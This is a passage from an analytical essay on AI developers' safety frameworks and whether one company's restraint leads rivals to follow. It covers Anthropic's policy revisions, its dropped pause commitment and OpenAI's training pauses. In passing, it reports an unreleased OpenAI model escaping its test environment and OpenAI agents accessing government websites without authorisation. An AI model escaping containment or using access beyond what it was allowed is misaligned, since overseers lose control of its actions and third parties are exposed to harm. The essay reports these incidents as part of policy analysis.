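Such clauses could encourage restraint, much like an offer to pay if others pay. Suppose the leader in the example promises to wait only if the rival does. The rival then sells 30 whether both wait or both release, so it gains no sales by releasing and prefers to wait because the risk is lower. But this works only if the rival believes the promise and the leader can see whether the rival is doing the safety work. OpenAI's clause is a weaker incentive because OpenAI says only what it might do. If many companies have such clauses, one careless developer could also give all of them a reason to relax.

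Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes conditional promises that work in the other direction, with Anthropic doing more in certain situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
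| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under these promises, Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead and so would lose little by waiting, or if its competitors were equally careful. The promises leave out the hardest case, in which a careless competitor is close behind and Anthropic could lose the most by waiting. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so a competitor that wants Anthropic to match its safeguards has to make them visible.

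### Why Anthropic dropped its duty to pause

Anthropic had already loosened its policy in smaller ways. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024, after finishing one round of full evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. Other revisions added requirements, including a new threshold for weapons capabilities in March 2025.

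The February 2026 revision was much larger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic separated the measures it planned to take regardless of other companies from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This view that unilateral restraint is wasted resembles the example in which the leader waits and the rival releases. But Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen. It dropped the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, so the episode is no evidence of how they would have responded to a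 pause.

Anthropic also explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. This undermines the idea of leading through information, since a company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can't convey much to others by acting cautiously.

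Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Comments to the press emphasized competition. Firstpost cites a statement in which a company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

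Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that such commitments by AI companies were worthless. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. In the Bolivian villages, a small gift from the president seems to have reduced giving by others, and a leader's retreat could have a similar effect. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their clauses about rivals a year earlier, so Anthropic's retreat can't explain those clauses.

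Anthropic replaced the duty to pause with public goals, regular reports on risk, and outside review in some cases. It clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The public goals are not binding, but the company has met some of them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

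One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold.

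METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public data to examine Anthropic's August report on these risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A competitor that had relied on Anthropic's own assessment might therefore have learned of the acceleration months late.

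### Did rivals follow when a company slowed down?

The events of 2026 are a more direct test, because companies began to accept delays as well as write policies. OpenAI moved before Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). This was fast imitation, but agreeing in a social media post requires little sacrifice. Amodei's call also may not have prompted their agreement. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier, and an incident at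 OpenAI had already given Altman a reason to slow down.

Later that month, OpenAI announced another training pause. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the decision to growing reports of AI agents going rogue. Some of OpenAI's own agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI then held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. The delay was a costly act of the kind Hermalin describes, and OpenAI knew more about the model than its competitors did.

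OpenAI's delay does not seem to have stopped others from releasing models. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zinner describes as the company's newest released model, is dated six weeks later. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Competitors may have made their models safer in response without announcing it, or learned little because they thought the fault was specific to OpenAI's model. It is also unclear whether they gained customers from the delay.

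The day after OpenAI announced the delay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Earlier in September, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

This is one of the better cases for Anthropic's influence, since the wider agreement came within three weeks of Anthropic's promise and included a similar one. But the White House was also pressuring the companies, and Beaumont says they faced new demands for accountability.

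Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It would not begin pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

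Anthropic also promised an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The waiting period could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the waiting periods Anthropic is willing to accept are hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes the dangerous stage might be six generations of models away, in which case the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. A short wait is also a small sacrifice for Anthropic, so rivals can learn little from it about how serious Anthropic thinks the danger is. It may still show other companies that they could work under such a rule, if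 they were unsure.

Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both ideas support the general aim, but neither is itself a matching delay.

### Did Anthropic's example cause the imitation?

All the leading developers could read Anthropic's policy in 2023, so there is no comparison group of similar companies that never saw it. Other developers may have later adopted similar policies because of Anthropic's, or because of the same worries and political pressure that led Anthropic to write its own.

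The timing is good evidence that the summits led developers to adopt safety frameworks. In July 2023, before Anthropic's policy existed, the White House obtained safety promises from seven AI companies. That autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit. Several later frameworks appeared around the deadline set at the Seoul summit. The adopters included Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which were probably responding more to the summit than to competition from Anthropic.

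California, New York and the European Union have since introduced requirements for leading developers, which give companies another reason to publish frameworks. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so the law doesn't explain everything that companies do.

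Anthropic sees the laws as part of its success because it believes the voluntary policies helped shape them. If that's right, treating the laws only as a rival explanation for other companies' behaviour would understate Anthropic's influence. Its example might have changed that behaviour mainly by showing legislators what they could reasonably require. A legal requirement also reduces the problem in the numerical example, because a rival can't lawfully skip the work when the leader does it.

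Amodei describes a more direct route: when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, and it could make responsible practices a competitive advantage instead of a disadvantage. But Amodei is a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and recruits may give the reasons they think Anthropic wants to hear.

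One could test this explanation by comparing developers that recruit from the same pool as Anthropic with those that don't. If Amodei is right, a practice should spread faster in the first group, especially before any law or summit requires it.

Direct evidence of displacement is even harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite careless competitors, rather than careful ones, as a reason to do less. But a company that quietly relied on others' safety research would have no reason to admit it. Published research may well have saved competitors some work. Nobody can tell whether total effort rose without knowing how much those competitors would otherwise have done.

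Leading in AI also has a drawback that doesn't arise with the flood wall. Amodei acknowledges that a race to the top works better when the careful company is ahead, but also that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into racing towards both better safeguards and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade, arguing that even Anthropic's standards are too low, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can also set an example from second place. A competitor could copy all of Anthropic's safeguards and still become more dangerous if it also built more powerful models sooner to keep up.
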